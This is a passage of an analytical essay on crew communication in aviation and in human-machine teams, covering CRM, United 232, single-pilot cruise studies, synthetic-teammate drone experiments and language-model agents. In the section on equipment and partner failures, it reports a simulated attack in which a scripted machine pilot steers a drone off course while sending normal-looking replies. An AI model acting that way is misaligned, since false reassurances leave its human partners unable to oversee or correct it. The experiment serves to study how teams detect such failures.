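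The sailors on the telephone line could hear one another's reports, so they could catch a bearing that made no sense. Because sailors usually started in the simpler jobs and moved up, the senior ones knew the junior jobs well enough to spot errors in them. The junior sailors also learned by listening. Hutchins found similar checks in airline cockpits. Before landing, a crew looks up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight, and both pilots set markers at those speeds on their own airspeed dials, so either pilot can notice if the two sets differ.

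Talk can also help before anyone understands the problem. During the 1987 fuel leak, the second officer mentioned only an odd gauge reading, but this was enough to make the captain look around.

A remark does no good if the listener doesn't hear it or misunderstands it. In 1991, the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan wrote that partners in a conversation rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. To add something to it, the speaker needs evidence that the listener has understood, which may be just a nod, an "uh-huh", or a reply that makes sense only if the listener understood. Clark and Brennan called this process grounding, and noted that people look for as much evidence as their current purpose requires. Casual conversation may require very little, but when an air traffic controller assigns an altitude, the pilot has to repeat it,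 and the controller listens for errors.

Researchers who study teams also distinguish between pushing information (offering it before a partner asks) and pulling it (asking for it). They sometimes divide the number of offers by the number of requests and treat a high ratio as a sign that team members anticipate one another's needs. The ratio is crude, since a partner who constantly offers useless information would also score well.

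This distinction helps explain why silent compensation is dangerous. A captain can pull information from an autopilot by looking at the control wheel, but has no reason to look unless something already seems wrong. If a fault is slow and hidden, someone has to push the information to the captain.

### Do crews that talk more fly better?

Several simulator studies have linked crew talk to performance. In 1981, Foushee and Manos published an analysis of conversations among Boeing 747 crews who had flown the same difficult simulated trip. Crews that communicated more tended to perform better. Crews that commented more often on the state of the flight made fewer errors in operating the aircraft's systems, and crews that acknowledged one another's remarks more often also made fewer errors.

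When crews talk and what they say also matter. Judith Orasanu, a NASA psychologist, found that captains of the better crews talked more about their plans and the problems they expected, much of it while the workload was still low. When trouble came, these crews already knew what their captains intended. Sexton and Helmreich later found that crews that said "we" more often tended to make fewer errors.

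These correlations don't establish that talk improves flying. Skilled crews may have more attention to spare for conversation, and a crew that says "we" may already get along well. Giving every crew the same scenario rules out differences in how hard their flights were, but the crews may still differ in ability. A better test would be to train some crews to talk differently and compare them with others.

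The National Academies' *Workload Transition* reviews other kinds of work, in ships' combat information centres, nuclear control rooms and hospital emergency rooms. It tentatively reaches a compatible conclusion, that a team's effectiveness depends heavily on sharing information and coordinating who monitors what.

Talk can also do harm. On 31 August 1988, a Delta Air Lines Boeing 727 crashed on takeoff from Dallas–Fort Worth, killing 14 people. The pilots had joked and chatted at length while taxiing and tried to take off without setting the flaps. *CRM in the Cockpit* (2025), a study of crew communication, uses this accident to show how casual conversation can distract a crew. Norman praised the "informal chatter" of experienced crews, but US rules had banned non-essential conversation during taxi, takeoff and landing since 1981.

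### United Airlines Flight 232

The best-known example of good crew communication comes from an accident that happened three weeks after Norman presented his paper. On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet, about an hour after the aircraft left Denver. The damage disabled all three hydraulic systems and therefore the flight controls. The crew had no procedure for this. The pilots found that they could steer roughly by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines, and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa. The aircraft crashed on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

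Investigators later had other DC-10 pilots try the same thing in a simulator. These pilots could control the direction, the speed or the touchdown point, but not all three at once. The NTSB concluded that the real crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations."

*CRM in the Cockpit* analyses the transcript of the final 33 and a half minutes. The transcript is missing some passages but still contains 478 speaking turns, about 14 a minute. The captain, Al Haynes, took 37% of the turns. The first officer, the flight engineer and Denny Fitch, an off-duty training captain who had come forward to help, took another 41%. Most of the rest came from the air traffic controller.

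One exchange near the start shows how grounding works. Haynes told the controller that the aircraft could only turn left, then almost at once corrected himself and said it could only turn right. The controller replied that he understood they could only make right turns, and Haynes confirmed it. The correction took a few seconds, and without it the controller might have given the crew instructions they couldn't follow.

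Haynes also asked his crew for ideas about lowering the landing gear. Fitch suggested using the alternate lever, but the conversation turned to the brakes and ended without a decision. Haynes later asked again, proposed letting the gear fall under its own weight, and got an immediate yes. An order might have been quicker the first time, but nobody on board had landed an aircraft in this condition, and the captain knew no more than the others about how to do it.

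The crew's communication also caused problems. The airline's maintenance staff repeatedly asked the flight engineer to confirm the hydraulic failure and had no advice to offer, so Haynes eventually told the engineer to stop talking to them and help in the cockpit. In the last three minutes, the pilots had to ask the controller three times to repeat the wind speed or the airport's elevation. Haynes explained one of these requests by saying that three of them were talking at once.

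The crew's success is often credited to their training. United had run a programme in leadership and teamwork since 1980. Predmore (1991), in *Microcoding of communications in accident investigation*, analysed the speech of this crew and the crew of United Flight 811, a Boeing 747 that had lost a cargo door earlier the same year. Both captains said the training had helped significantly.

Their opinion deserves some weight, but a captain can't know how the same crew would have done without the training. Haynes put luck first among the reasons so many people survived. The weather was good and the land was flat. The three regular crew members were very experienced and had flown together six times in the previous 90 days. Fitch's presence was also lucky, since he took over the throttles and freed the others to do other work.

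### Five flights that lost both engines

Comparing several accidents of the same type should show more clearly what communication contributes. Sarter and colleagues compared five flights that lost both engines and rated how well the pilots communicated with each other and with air traffic control.

| Flight | Altitude at engine loss (feet) | Talk within the crew | Talk with controllers | Outcome |
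|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 | 16,500 | Good | Good | 1 of 45 injured |
| Air Transat 236 | 39,000 and 33,000 | Good | Good | 18 of 306 injured |
| SAS 751 | About 3,000 | Good | Good | 92 of 129 injured |
| Tuninter 1153 | 23,000 and 22,000 | Good | Poor | 16 of 39 killed |
| TransAsia 235 | About 1,500 | Insufficient | Delayed | 43 of 58 killed |

The researchers concluded that good communication distinguished the three better outcomes from the two worse ones. Their ratings only partly support this, because they rated communication within the Tuninter crew, one of the two with worse outcomes, as good. That flight's recorded communication problem was with a controller who had trouble understanding English, so the pilots lost time repeating requests.

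The TransAsia flight is the clearest case of poor crew communication. Its pilots shut down their working engine without a proper cross-check, an error that a second pilot should be able to catch. But they also had the least altitude, so they had very little time. Low altitude doesn't always lead to deaths, since everyone survived when the Scandinavian crew lost their engines at only about 3,000 feet.

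The researchers had chosen the three successes because they ended well, and they knew every outcome when they rated the crews. Knowing that everybody survived makes it easy to hear calm cooperation on a recording.

### The captain who did not answer

Norman's case of the collapsed captain is an example of dangerous silence between two people. On 17 June 1979, an Air New England commuter aircraft was approaching Hyannis on Cape Cod. The first officer told the captain that they were too low and made all but one of the required calls. The captain answered none of them. He had become incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The aircraft crashed, killing him and seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers.

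The first officer gave the captain information but got no evidence that he had understood it. Normally that would be alarming, but this captain rarely answered, although the rules required him to, and he often flew low. According to Norman, he was also the president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. The NTSB thought that the captain's silence probably would not have alerted the first officer, but that the steep descent and high speed should have.

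Many airlines now teach pilots to suspect incapacitation after a second unanswered challenge, but this works only if captains normally answer. Suppose a healthy captain answers 95% of calls and an incapacitated captain answers none. Silence is then 20 times as likely from the incapacitated captain, so one unanswered call multiplies the odds of incapacitation by 20. Two multiply them by 400, if the healthy captain's lapses are independent. If the healthy captain answers only 5% of calls, two unanswered calls raise the odds by only about 11%.

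A simulator study by United Airlines suggests that the problem at Cape Cod was not limited to one difficult captain. In the study, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated while flying an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the simulated ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it, and first officers were very reluctant to take control.

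These first officers had a human partner beside them and good reason to speak up. Norman was right that the accident shows poor communication can do harm without automation, but the accident also weakens his fifth premise. He wrote that the crew would have discovered the incapacitation if they had been "better socialized," followed the normal procedures for calls and responses, and treated each other as equals. If so, the communication he called natural depends on training, rules and a captain who wants to hear from others.

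### Training and rank

In 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people in the worst accident in aviation history. The captain of one had dismissed concerns raised by his crew. The following year, a United crew became so absorbed in a landing gear problem that they ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon. Linguists who studied transcripts of eight airline accidents found that crew members failed to get the captain to discuss a new topic or accept a suggestion partly because they spoke tentatively or indirectly.

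NASA held a workshop on these problems in 1979, and airlines then developed the training now called crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to use all the people and information available to them. Early courses tried to make captains less authoritarian and junior pilots more assertive. Later courses put more emphasis on teamwork, including with cabin crew and controllers. CRM training became mandatory for pilots worldwide in 1995.

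An NTSB review of 37 major US accidents between 1978 and 1990 found that the captain was flying in 30 of them. Captains and first officers each fly about half the time, so if CRM had removed the effects of rank, each should have been flying in about half of the accidents. If the two pilots had equal chances, the captain would be flying in 30 or more of the 37 accidents in only about one in 10,000 such reviews. In 31 of the accidents, a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge the other's errors. The NTSB drew no conclusion from how often the captain was flying.

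Becker and Ayton looked for the same pattern in accidents and serious incidents that happened after CRM became mandatory. They examined 841 events worldwide between 2000 and 2020 that killed 5,318 people. Significantly more events and deaths occurred when the captain was flying, and the captain's share of events rose over the period. They concluded that training had failed to prevent ineffective teamwork.

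There are other possible explanations. Captains may keep the hardest flights for themselves, and at a few airports or in very poor visibility the rules may require them to fly. A captain who is flying must also command the flight, and may be overloaded even if the first officer speaks up promptly. Captains taking over in emergencies can't account for most of the events, because Becker and Ayton found that 72% began without any emergency and in an airworthy aircraft. The number of accidents CRM prevented can't be determined from the data, since there is no comparison group of untrained crews.

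A simulator experiment that Becker and Ayton describe comes closer to isolating the effect of rank. The researchers gave 62 airline pilots an approach with a tailwind, in conditions that required them to abandon the landing, but only about half did. Captains and first officers made similar decisions when they were flying, but captains were significantly more likely to call off the landing when they were monitoring. First officers could evidently recognise a bad approach as well as captains when flying, so rank probably affected their willingness to intervene when monitoring. Captains' greater experience as monitors may also have contributed to the difference.

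People talk readily when they work together, and Norman was right to see this as an advantage over a silent machine. But the talk that prevents accidents includes questioning a superior and insisting on an answer, which crews don't reliably do without training and don't always do with it. His first officer's remark about correcting more and more is a good model for designers, but it describes a junior pilot who can speak up easily, and not all junior pilots can.

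### One pilot alone in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which the industry calls extended minimum-crew operations. The second pilot's absence should matter least when the flight is routine, but the remaining pilot would lose the running conversation that Norman thought kept crews alert.

American simulator experiments found disadvantages to having only one active pilot. Sarter and colleagues report that, in one scenario with unreliable airspeed, two-thirds of two-pilot crews noticed a warning light before a more conspicuous alarm went off, compared with 56% when one pilot had been resting and 33% when a pilot flew alone. In another case, the flying pilot didn't tell a returning colleague which checklist items were complete, and the colleague wrongly assumed that the rest had been done. A study summarised by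 Werfelman also found that two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately, and controlled the aircraft's path better.

In a larger investigation commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared the proposed operation with normal two-pilot flights. Their *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study tiredness, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to study normal flying and equipment failures. The solo periods in the concept lasted 150 minutes, including the time for the resting pilot to wake up and receive a briefing. Because the samples were small, the researchers advised caution about at least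 one of the results.

Almost all the pilots in the A350 experiment worried about losing the second pilot's monitoring and checks. One of them, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The two pilots discovered the error only after the resting pilot returned and they went through the decision together. One case can't provide an error rate, but it shows how a second pilot can help catch a mistake. A pilot reviewing a decision alone may repeat the assumption that caused the error.

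When crews had to end the solo period early, they reported difficulty coming back together as a crew. The returning pilot had just woken up and had not followed the flight for a long time, so the flying pilot had to rebuild their common ground while handling whatever had gone wrong. In ordinary two-pilot flying, crews build much of this common ground gradually, through remarks and shared observations. The researchers had not given the crews a specific procedure for briefing the returning pilot, so a good procedure might reduce the difficulty.

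Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period. A real emergency might be harder, because the resting pilot in the test was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, though for less than three minutes. The A320 experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on crews' performance after an early return, although earlier research suggests that the effects can last up to 35 minutes. Planned returns raised no particular concerns, and the lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower. But low workload has its own risks. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

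A sleeping colleague also can't notice that the flying pilot has become incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues wanted any automatic monitor to detect incapacitation about as well as a second pilot does, and took an average of 90 seconds from a 1971 simulation as the standard. Detection times there ranged from 30 seconds to four minutes, the same range the NTSB gave for the United study in which a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. A monitor that only matched the 90-second average could be too slow on an approach, but an aircraft in cruise is much higher and, under the proposal, would be on autopilot. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation.

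Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that the proposed operation is as safe as flying with two pilots, which is a weaker finding than that it is more dangerous. They could not test whether the manufacturers' planned equipment would replace the missing checks, because the manufacturers had not given them details of it. EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits and decided to focus on new technology that helps two-pilot crews. It may reconsider smaller crews once that technology has proved its value.

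Unions representing pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA) went further in *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, which they submitted to the UN's aviation agency in August 2025. They argued that the risks were already beyond tolerable levels. The simulator results don't establish that, and the unions have an interest in keeping two pilots at work. But they also raised a problem that a few simulator sessions would not reveal. New pilots learn much of their job by working beside experienced ones, as Hutchins's sailors did, and they would have less chance to do so if one of the two were asleep.

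## Communication between people and machine team members

Nobody designed the autopilots in Norman's cases to talk with their crews, so those cases don't show whether a machine built to keep people informed could do so. A fairer test of his sixth premise needs a machine designed to be a partner. Researchers in Arizona ran such a test in the 2010s, with a program that flew a simulated drone alongside two people. By then, other researchers had worked out what such a partner would have to do.

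### What joint work requires

Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, including David Woods, extended Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to other shared activities, such as relay races and driving in traffic, in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). They counted an activity as joint only if the parties intend to work together and their actions depend on each other, so two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms would not qualify.

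One of their examples is a convoy of two cars. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere nearby, so he plans to follow her. This works only if Alice knows he is behind her, because she has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid losing him at traffic lights. Suppose a friend arranges this and Bob isn't sure Alice agreed to it. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and stop following her, and she may then circle back to look for him.

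Alice and Bob lacked what Klein and colleagues called a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together. Each party agrees to give up some short-term goals for the joint work, help repair misunderstandings, and warn the others before dropping out. The parties must also be able to predict one another's actions reasonably well, and to change their own when a partner needs them to. Finally, they need common ground, which the group described as something partners keep testing and repairing as they work.

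A short exchange between two anaesthetists shows how few words team members can need to restore a shared understanding. The senior anaesthetist returned to the operating room, saw on the monitors that the patient's heart was beating fast, and remarked on it. The junior one replied that this was better than a slow heartbeat. The senior anaesthetist could tell from this that the heart had slowed earlier and that the treatment had then sped it up too much, and the two could start looking for the cause.

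By these standards, the autopilot on China Airlines Flight 006 broke the compact when it reached its limit without warning the captain.

### Ten challenges for a machine partner

In 2004 the group also turned these requirements into ten challenges for engineers who want automation to be a "team player". In the earlier example, an airliner is slowly losing fuel from its right wing while a machine flies it and two pilots supervise.

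To keep the Basic Compact, the machine would have to warn the pilots that it will soon be unable to hold the wings level. It would also need a model of what the pilots are doing and whether they are having trouble. If the captain is talking on the radio and the first officer hasn't checked the fuel for half an hour, the machine should be able to infer that neither of them knows about the leak.

The machine would have to be predictable and easy to redirect. The pilots need to know that it won't pump fuel into the leaking wing on its own, and they need a quick way to forbid this until someone has looked at the damage. The group suggested that people set such limits as explicit policies, which they could change while the machine was working. The group also saw a conflict, because a machine that adapts to its users and circumstances becomes harder to predict.

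The machine would have to make its state and intentions obvious to the pilots, including how far it has turned the control wheel, whether the correction is growing, and what it will do when it reaches its limit. It would also have to interpret the pilots' signals. If the first officer checks the fuel and then looks out at the right wing, a human colleague can guess what she suspects. A machine would need suitable sensors and a lot of knowledge about pilots to make the same guess.

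The leak may also change the purpose of the flight. The machine would then have to negotiate goals, for example by proposing a nearer airport and accepting the captain's reasons for preferring another. It would also have to offer a tentative route and revise it as the pilots object or the leak gets worse, whereas most planning software takes in a set of goals and returns a finished plan.

The last two challenges concern attention and effort. The machine would have to draw the pilots' attention to the leak without burying it among minor messages, which a fixed alarm threshold does badly. It would also have to limit the effort of coordinating, because every message takes time to read and answer. The group thought machines should adapt to the people who use them rather than the other way round.

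The list of ten challenges came from studies of human teams and cockpit automation. The group had no experiment showing that a machine that met all ten would prevent accidents, and they thought no machine foreseeable at the time could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought some machines might eventually manage a reduced version, as a young child or a novice does, but would take words literally and anticipate poorly.

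### A program in the pilot's seat

The Arizona experiments, led by the cognitive psychologist Nancy Cooke, used a team of three. A navigator plans the drone's route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point, a pilot controls the aircraft, and a photographer operates the camera. They have to take good photographs of targets on the ground, and none of them has all the information they need. *The Synthetic Teammate as a Team Player in Command-and-Control Teams* (Demir, McNeese and colleagues, 2016) describes the best order for sharing it. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on a speed and altitude that suit the camera, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture was good.

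The US Air Force Research Laboratory built a program to take the pilot's role, using ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition with separate modules for vision, memory, movement and intentions. The program read and wrote English in a text chat. According to *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016), it had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, making it one of the largest cognitive models ever built.

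Thirty teams took part, ten in each of three groups. In the first group, the program was the pilot. In the second, the pilot was a volunteer as inexperienced as the other two team members. In the third, the pilot was an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for offering and requesting information at the right moments. Each team flew five missions of up to 40 minutes, and everyone communicated by text chat.

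The mission score started at 1,000 and lost points for alarms, missed targets and a slow rate of good photos. Target efficiency also started at 1,000, and lost one point for each second the drone spent near a target and 200 for each bad or missed photo. Experimenters rated each team's coordination and counted several kinds of message. The table gives averages.

| Measure | Program as pilot | Novice as pilot | Expert as pilot |
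|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target efficiency | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Coordination rating (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates within the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) reported in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* that the program's teams matched the novices' teams in mission performance but processed targets more slowly. The difference in mission score was not statistically significant, but with ten teams of each kind, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The 46-point gap in target efficiency is equivalent to 46 extra seconds at each target, or about one more bad or missed photo in every four targets.

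In 120 test runs with simple software partners, the program had an individual score of 889, well above the novice pilots' average. With two people as partners, it averaged 608. It could evidently fly the drone, so most of the drop probably came from working with people, as Klein's group would have expected. Technical problems may have caused some of it. In four missions the program stopped interacting with its partners altogether, even when they sent it clear and timely messages, and the researchers had to estimate the missing mission scores statistically.

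The expert's teams improved over the first four missions, while the program's teams scored lower on the last mission than on the first. Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, reported that the program's teams had the most regular pattern of communication and the novices' teams the least regular, and that teams with a pattern in between did best. This complicates the demand for predictable partners. A pilot who always asks the same thing at the same point is easy to predict, but a team also has to break its pattern when something new happens.

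The novices' results are hard to reconcile with Norman's argument. The pilots on the novice teams were human and could write whatever they liked, yet experimenters rated those teams' coordination no higher than that of teams that included the program. The ratings are rough, since the two raters agreed only fairly well, but they fit the evidence from cockpits that people don't reliably keep one another informed without training.

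### Did the people stop talking too?

Norman worried about the information people don't get from a silent machine. In ASU News' *We, robot* (2019), Cooke said that the program gave no information until someone asked for it, that its human partners responded by withholding information too, and that it became "everybody for themselves." She said the team worked fairly well until something went wrong and it had to adapt.

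Her slides illustrate this with an excerpt of about ten minutes from a chat log. The program sent three of the twelve messages, and all three were questions. It never mentioned its altitude, speed or anything it had noticed. When it asked for the point after the next target, the navigator took more than two minutes to supply it.

The published counts only partly support Cooke's account. The program's teams exchanged fewer status updates than the novices' teams, but the count covers all three members. Since the program volunteered little, it could account for the whole difference. Cooke and colleagues also described these teams as requesting more information than they volunteered. They based this on the low number of updates, the repeated requests, and questions about other members' status, which did not become rarer with practice. But the program's teams also asked fewer of these questions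 from the start, about five or six a mission, while the novices' teams began at 14 and came down to seven.

People may also have held back because they knew their partner was a machine. An earlier experiment in the series tested this with 20 teams. Every pilot was a human volunteer, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was a computer. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, reported as a preliminary observation that people ignored the supposed computer and wrote to it tersely. Cooke later told ASU News that people also gave it more commands and were less polite.

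The full results are milder. Teams told that their pilot was a computer sent about as many messages as the others, 109 a mission against 102, and had almost the same mission scores. They made more suggestions, 696 against 511 in total, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. They also liked the pilot better and were more willing to work with the same one again. Afterward, 90% of the navigators and photographers in these teams said they had suspected the pilot was human, but the question was leading, so the true number is unknown.

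Other studies did find that the label matters. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* describes 46 all-human teams, some of whom thought they were working with machines. Interviews afterwards found differences in how they had experienced the teamwork. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, found that this belief affected team performance, and that the effect showed in people's behaviour and physiological responses. The label may therefore explain some of the problems in mixed teams, but in the drone task its effect on mission scores was too small to explain much.

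### When the equipment or the partner fails

Norman's argument is about abnormal situations, but the experiment with the ACT-R pilot included few of them. Later experiments introduced failures on purpose. The researchers replaced the program with a hidden experimenter who followed a script and pretended to be a machine, known as the Wizard of Oz method, so that they could make the "machine" fail in the same way at the same point for every team.

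In one of these experiments, 22 teams flew ten missions. Sometimes a display went blank, and its user had to get the missing information from someone else. Sometimes the pilot misunderstood its partners or flew on before the photographer had taken the picture. In a simulated attack near the end of the last mission, the pilot steered the drone into the wrong area while sending replies that looked normal. According to Cooke, teams overcame 65% of the display failures and 64% of the pilot's failures, but only nine teams (41%) overcame the attack. With practice, teams got better at handling blank displays but worse at handling the pilot's mistakes, and they came to trust the pilot less.

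Norman's premise does not cover this attack. His autopilot gave too little information, whereas this pilot gave false reassurances. Its partners could discover the problem only by checking its replies against another source, such as the drone's position on the map.

Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, studied how people treated a machine pilot that never volunteered information. Thirty teams flew one routine mission and then four with failures. According to the abstract, trust and volunteered information both rose between the two humans under failures and fell between the humans and the machine. But in the detailed results, people volunteered more information to both partners under failures, although the photographer's increase towards the pilot fell just short of statistical significance. The navigator gave the pilot more information than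 anyone gave any other teammate.

Trust in the machine fell. The paper is less clear about trust between the humans. According to the discussion, it tended to increase, but in one of the results, navigators trusted photographers less in the missions with failures.

So people don't always stop sharing information when a teammate is silent. In this task the pilot needed information from both of the others, and they kept supplying it while trusting the pilot less. This is compatible with what Cooke saw in the earlier experiment. Bhatti and colleagues compared the same teams at different times and had no teams with a talkative pilot, so they can't rule out that people would have volunteered even more to a pilot that volunteered information to them.

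The routine mission also always came first, so the increase could be due to practice. In the ten-mission experiment, however, researchers counted messages in normal and abnormal periods of the same missions, and the results suggest that failures did play a part. Team members offered information 1.09 times a minute when all was well, 1.48 times during display failures and 1.73 times when the pilot was failing. The best teams increased their offers most, and they also asked more questions when the pilot failed. A team with an unreliable member has to ask what that member is doing, so those questions were not a sign of poor teamwork.

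### Training people through the machine

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a better partner could improve its human teammates. They too had 30 teams with a hidden human as pilot. In one group, the pilot sent and requested information earlier than usual during a single training mission. The second group was trained to expect less of the pilot and encouraged to keep trying when it failed. The third had ordinary training. Bhatti's paper describes the same three kinds of training and the same number of teams, so the two papers are almost certainly based on one experiment and should not count as independent evidence.

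After training with the prompt pilot, teams offered more information relative to how much they requested, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures. The researchers had expected the benefit to appear in failures of the displays and communication equipment. Teams trained to expect less of the pilot kept their trust in it steadier but performed no better than teams with ordinary training. According to *Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, the increase in information offered seemed to fade as the missions went on, so one training session may not be enough.

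Johnson and colleagues explain the result by entrainment, in which team members pick up one another's timing and habits of communication. If they are right, a machine that speaks up early may lead people to speak up more to each other, and a silent one may lead them to speak up less. A cockpit designer who judged an autopilot only by the information it displayed would miss this effect on the crew.

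### Vocabulary, text chat or silence

A sceptic could say that the program's failure had little to do with partnership, since it understood only part of what people wrote and everyone had to type. On this view, the shortfall would disappear if the program had good English and people could talk with it aloud.

Text chat is the easier of the two explanations to rule out, because all 30 teams in the experiment with the ACT-R pilot used it, including the expert's teams, who did best. The researchers had also compared ten teams that typed with ten that spoke. Team members took 10.5 seconds on average to open a typed message, and the speaking teams scored somewhat higher in every mission, but the difference was not significant. Typing probably slowed every team down a little, but it can't explain why the program's teams processed targets more slowly than other teams that typed.

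The restricted vocabulary is a more serious problem. The program had so much trouble with ordinary English that the researchers gave its partners a template for their messages, with the stated aim of getting past the language problem to study teamwork. But people who have to fit each message into a template have good reason to send fewer of them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a partner's limited understanding from the effect of how little it volunteers.

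The training experiment comes closer to separating the effects of poor English from those of failing to anticipate. With every team, the hidden pilot used text chat and a limited vocabulary, and every team believed it was a machine. The coordination training changed the timing of the pilot's messages, and this was enough to improve how the team worked afterwards. The expert pilot's script was also simple, consisting largely of asking for the right thing before it was late. The program's poor English probably made matters worse, but it could have been a better partner with the same English if it had anticipated what the others needed.

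Because these later experiments used a hidden human in place of a machine, they show how people respond to a partner with a certain script, but not whether a real machine could follow that script in a situation its designers had not foreseen, or how it would fail if it couldn't. An experimenter knows what the failure is and when it will start, while a real machine would first have to detect that something was wrong.

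The ACT-R program also predates modern language models, and the hidden experimenters imitated a machine with similar limits, so all these results are outdated as evidence of what machines can understand and say. They are still useful as evidence about people, who shared information more readily after working with a partner that offered it early. People also lost trust in a partner that kept failing, even while they continued to give it the information it needed.

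## Whether language models remove the two limits

A language model learns from examples, unlike the rule-based pilot program in the Arizona experiments. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

Norman called for automation intelligent enough to handle abnormal situations and communicate well with human crews. By late 2026, language-model agents had made great progress on handling abnormal situations. They also wrote fluently, but their partners often remained badly informed about what the agents had done.

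### Responding to a case nobody programmed

A simple autopilot can respond to a leaking wing tank only by turning the control wheel, because its designers decided in advance what it could measure and do.

An agent works in a less constrained loop. It receives a goal in ordinary language, along with text or images that describe the situation. The model writes a next step, such as a command to search a file. The surrounding software carries out the command and adds the result to what the model can read. This repeats until the model stops or a person stops it.

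When a company's website fails with an error that none of its engineers has seen before, a language model agent can search the code for the error message, guess at a cause, change a setting in a test copy and see whether the error goes away. It doesn't need a programmer to have written a rule for this error, because the model learned general methods from descriptions of many other faults and can combine them in a new order.

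A language model agent that can run commands loosens both of the limits on an ordinary controller. It can combine commands in a practically unlimited number of ways, which increases R, the number of available responses in Ashby's law. When two states of the world look the same, it can also often get another reading that distinguishes them, as the second officer of Qantas Flight 32 did when he walked back to look at the wing. But it can get only the readings that its tools provide, and it has to recognise that it needs one.

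The same flexibility makes the agent's behavior harder to predict. Mitchell and colleagues point out that because agents work without step-by-step instructions, nobody can list every sequence of actions they might take or every way they might fail. Testing before release therefore can't cover them all.

### What agents could do by late 2026

AI models have helped prove mathematical results that nobody could have programmed step by step, because nobody knew the steps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

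Agents can also do long practical jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 100 software tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. It passed a task only if the software passed every test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 67 of the 100 tasks, and the weakest of the nine models passed 39. The researchers left out design work that was hard to judge objectively, so the scores apply to jobs that a program can check.

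Sarter and colleagues used a 2021 account of AI in which systems could not keep learning after deployment. This has begun to change too. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Ou reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 improved substantially over ten plays of a board game, which no earlier model had done.

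Agents do less well when success is hard to check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post based on two case studies, also distinguishes tasks with easily verified results from open-ended research.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested invention directly by asking two agents to devise a method for training AI models that worked as well as a recent human method the agents had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 hours of AI chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers allowed for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

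Norman's first limit is therefore much weaker than it was in 1989, at least for work on a computer, where a machine with no prepared response can often find one. These tests can't show how an agent would do in a cockpit, where it might have only seconds and couldn't try a fix on a test copy first.

### How consistently models succeed

Someone who relies on a machine all day needs it to be right every time, and an average score can hide how often it is wrong. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, without tools, on 544 short questions that most people find easy. The questions came in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

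The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total. The best five averaged 85.8%.

If a model had an independent 97% chance of success on every try, it would get all sixteen tries right about 61% of the time, since 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61. The real figure is higher because a model answers most question families correctly every time and repeatedly gets a few wrong. Users can't tell which families to plan around, because those questions look as easy as the rest. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

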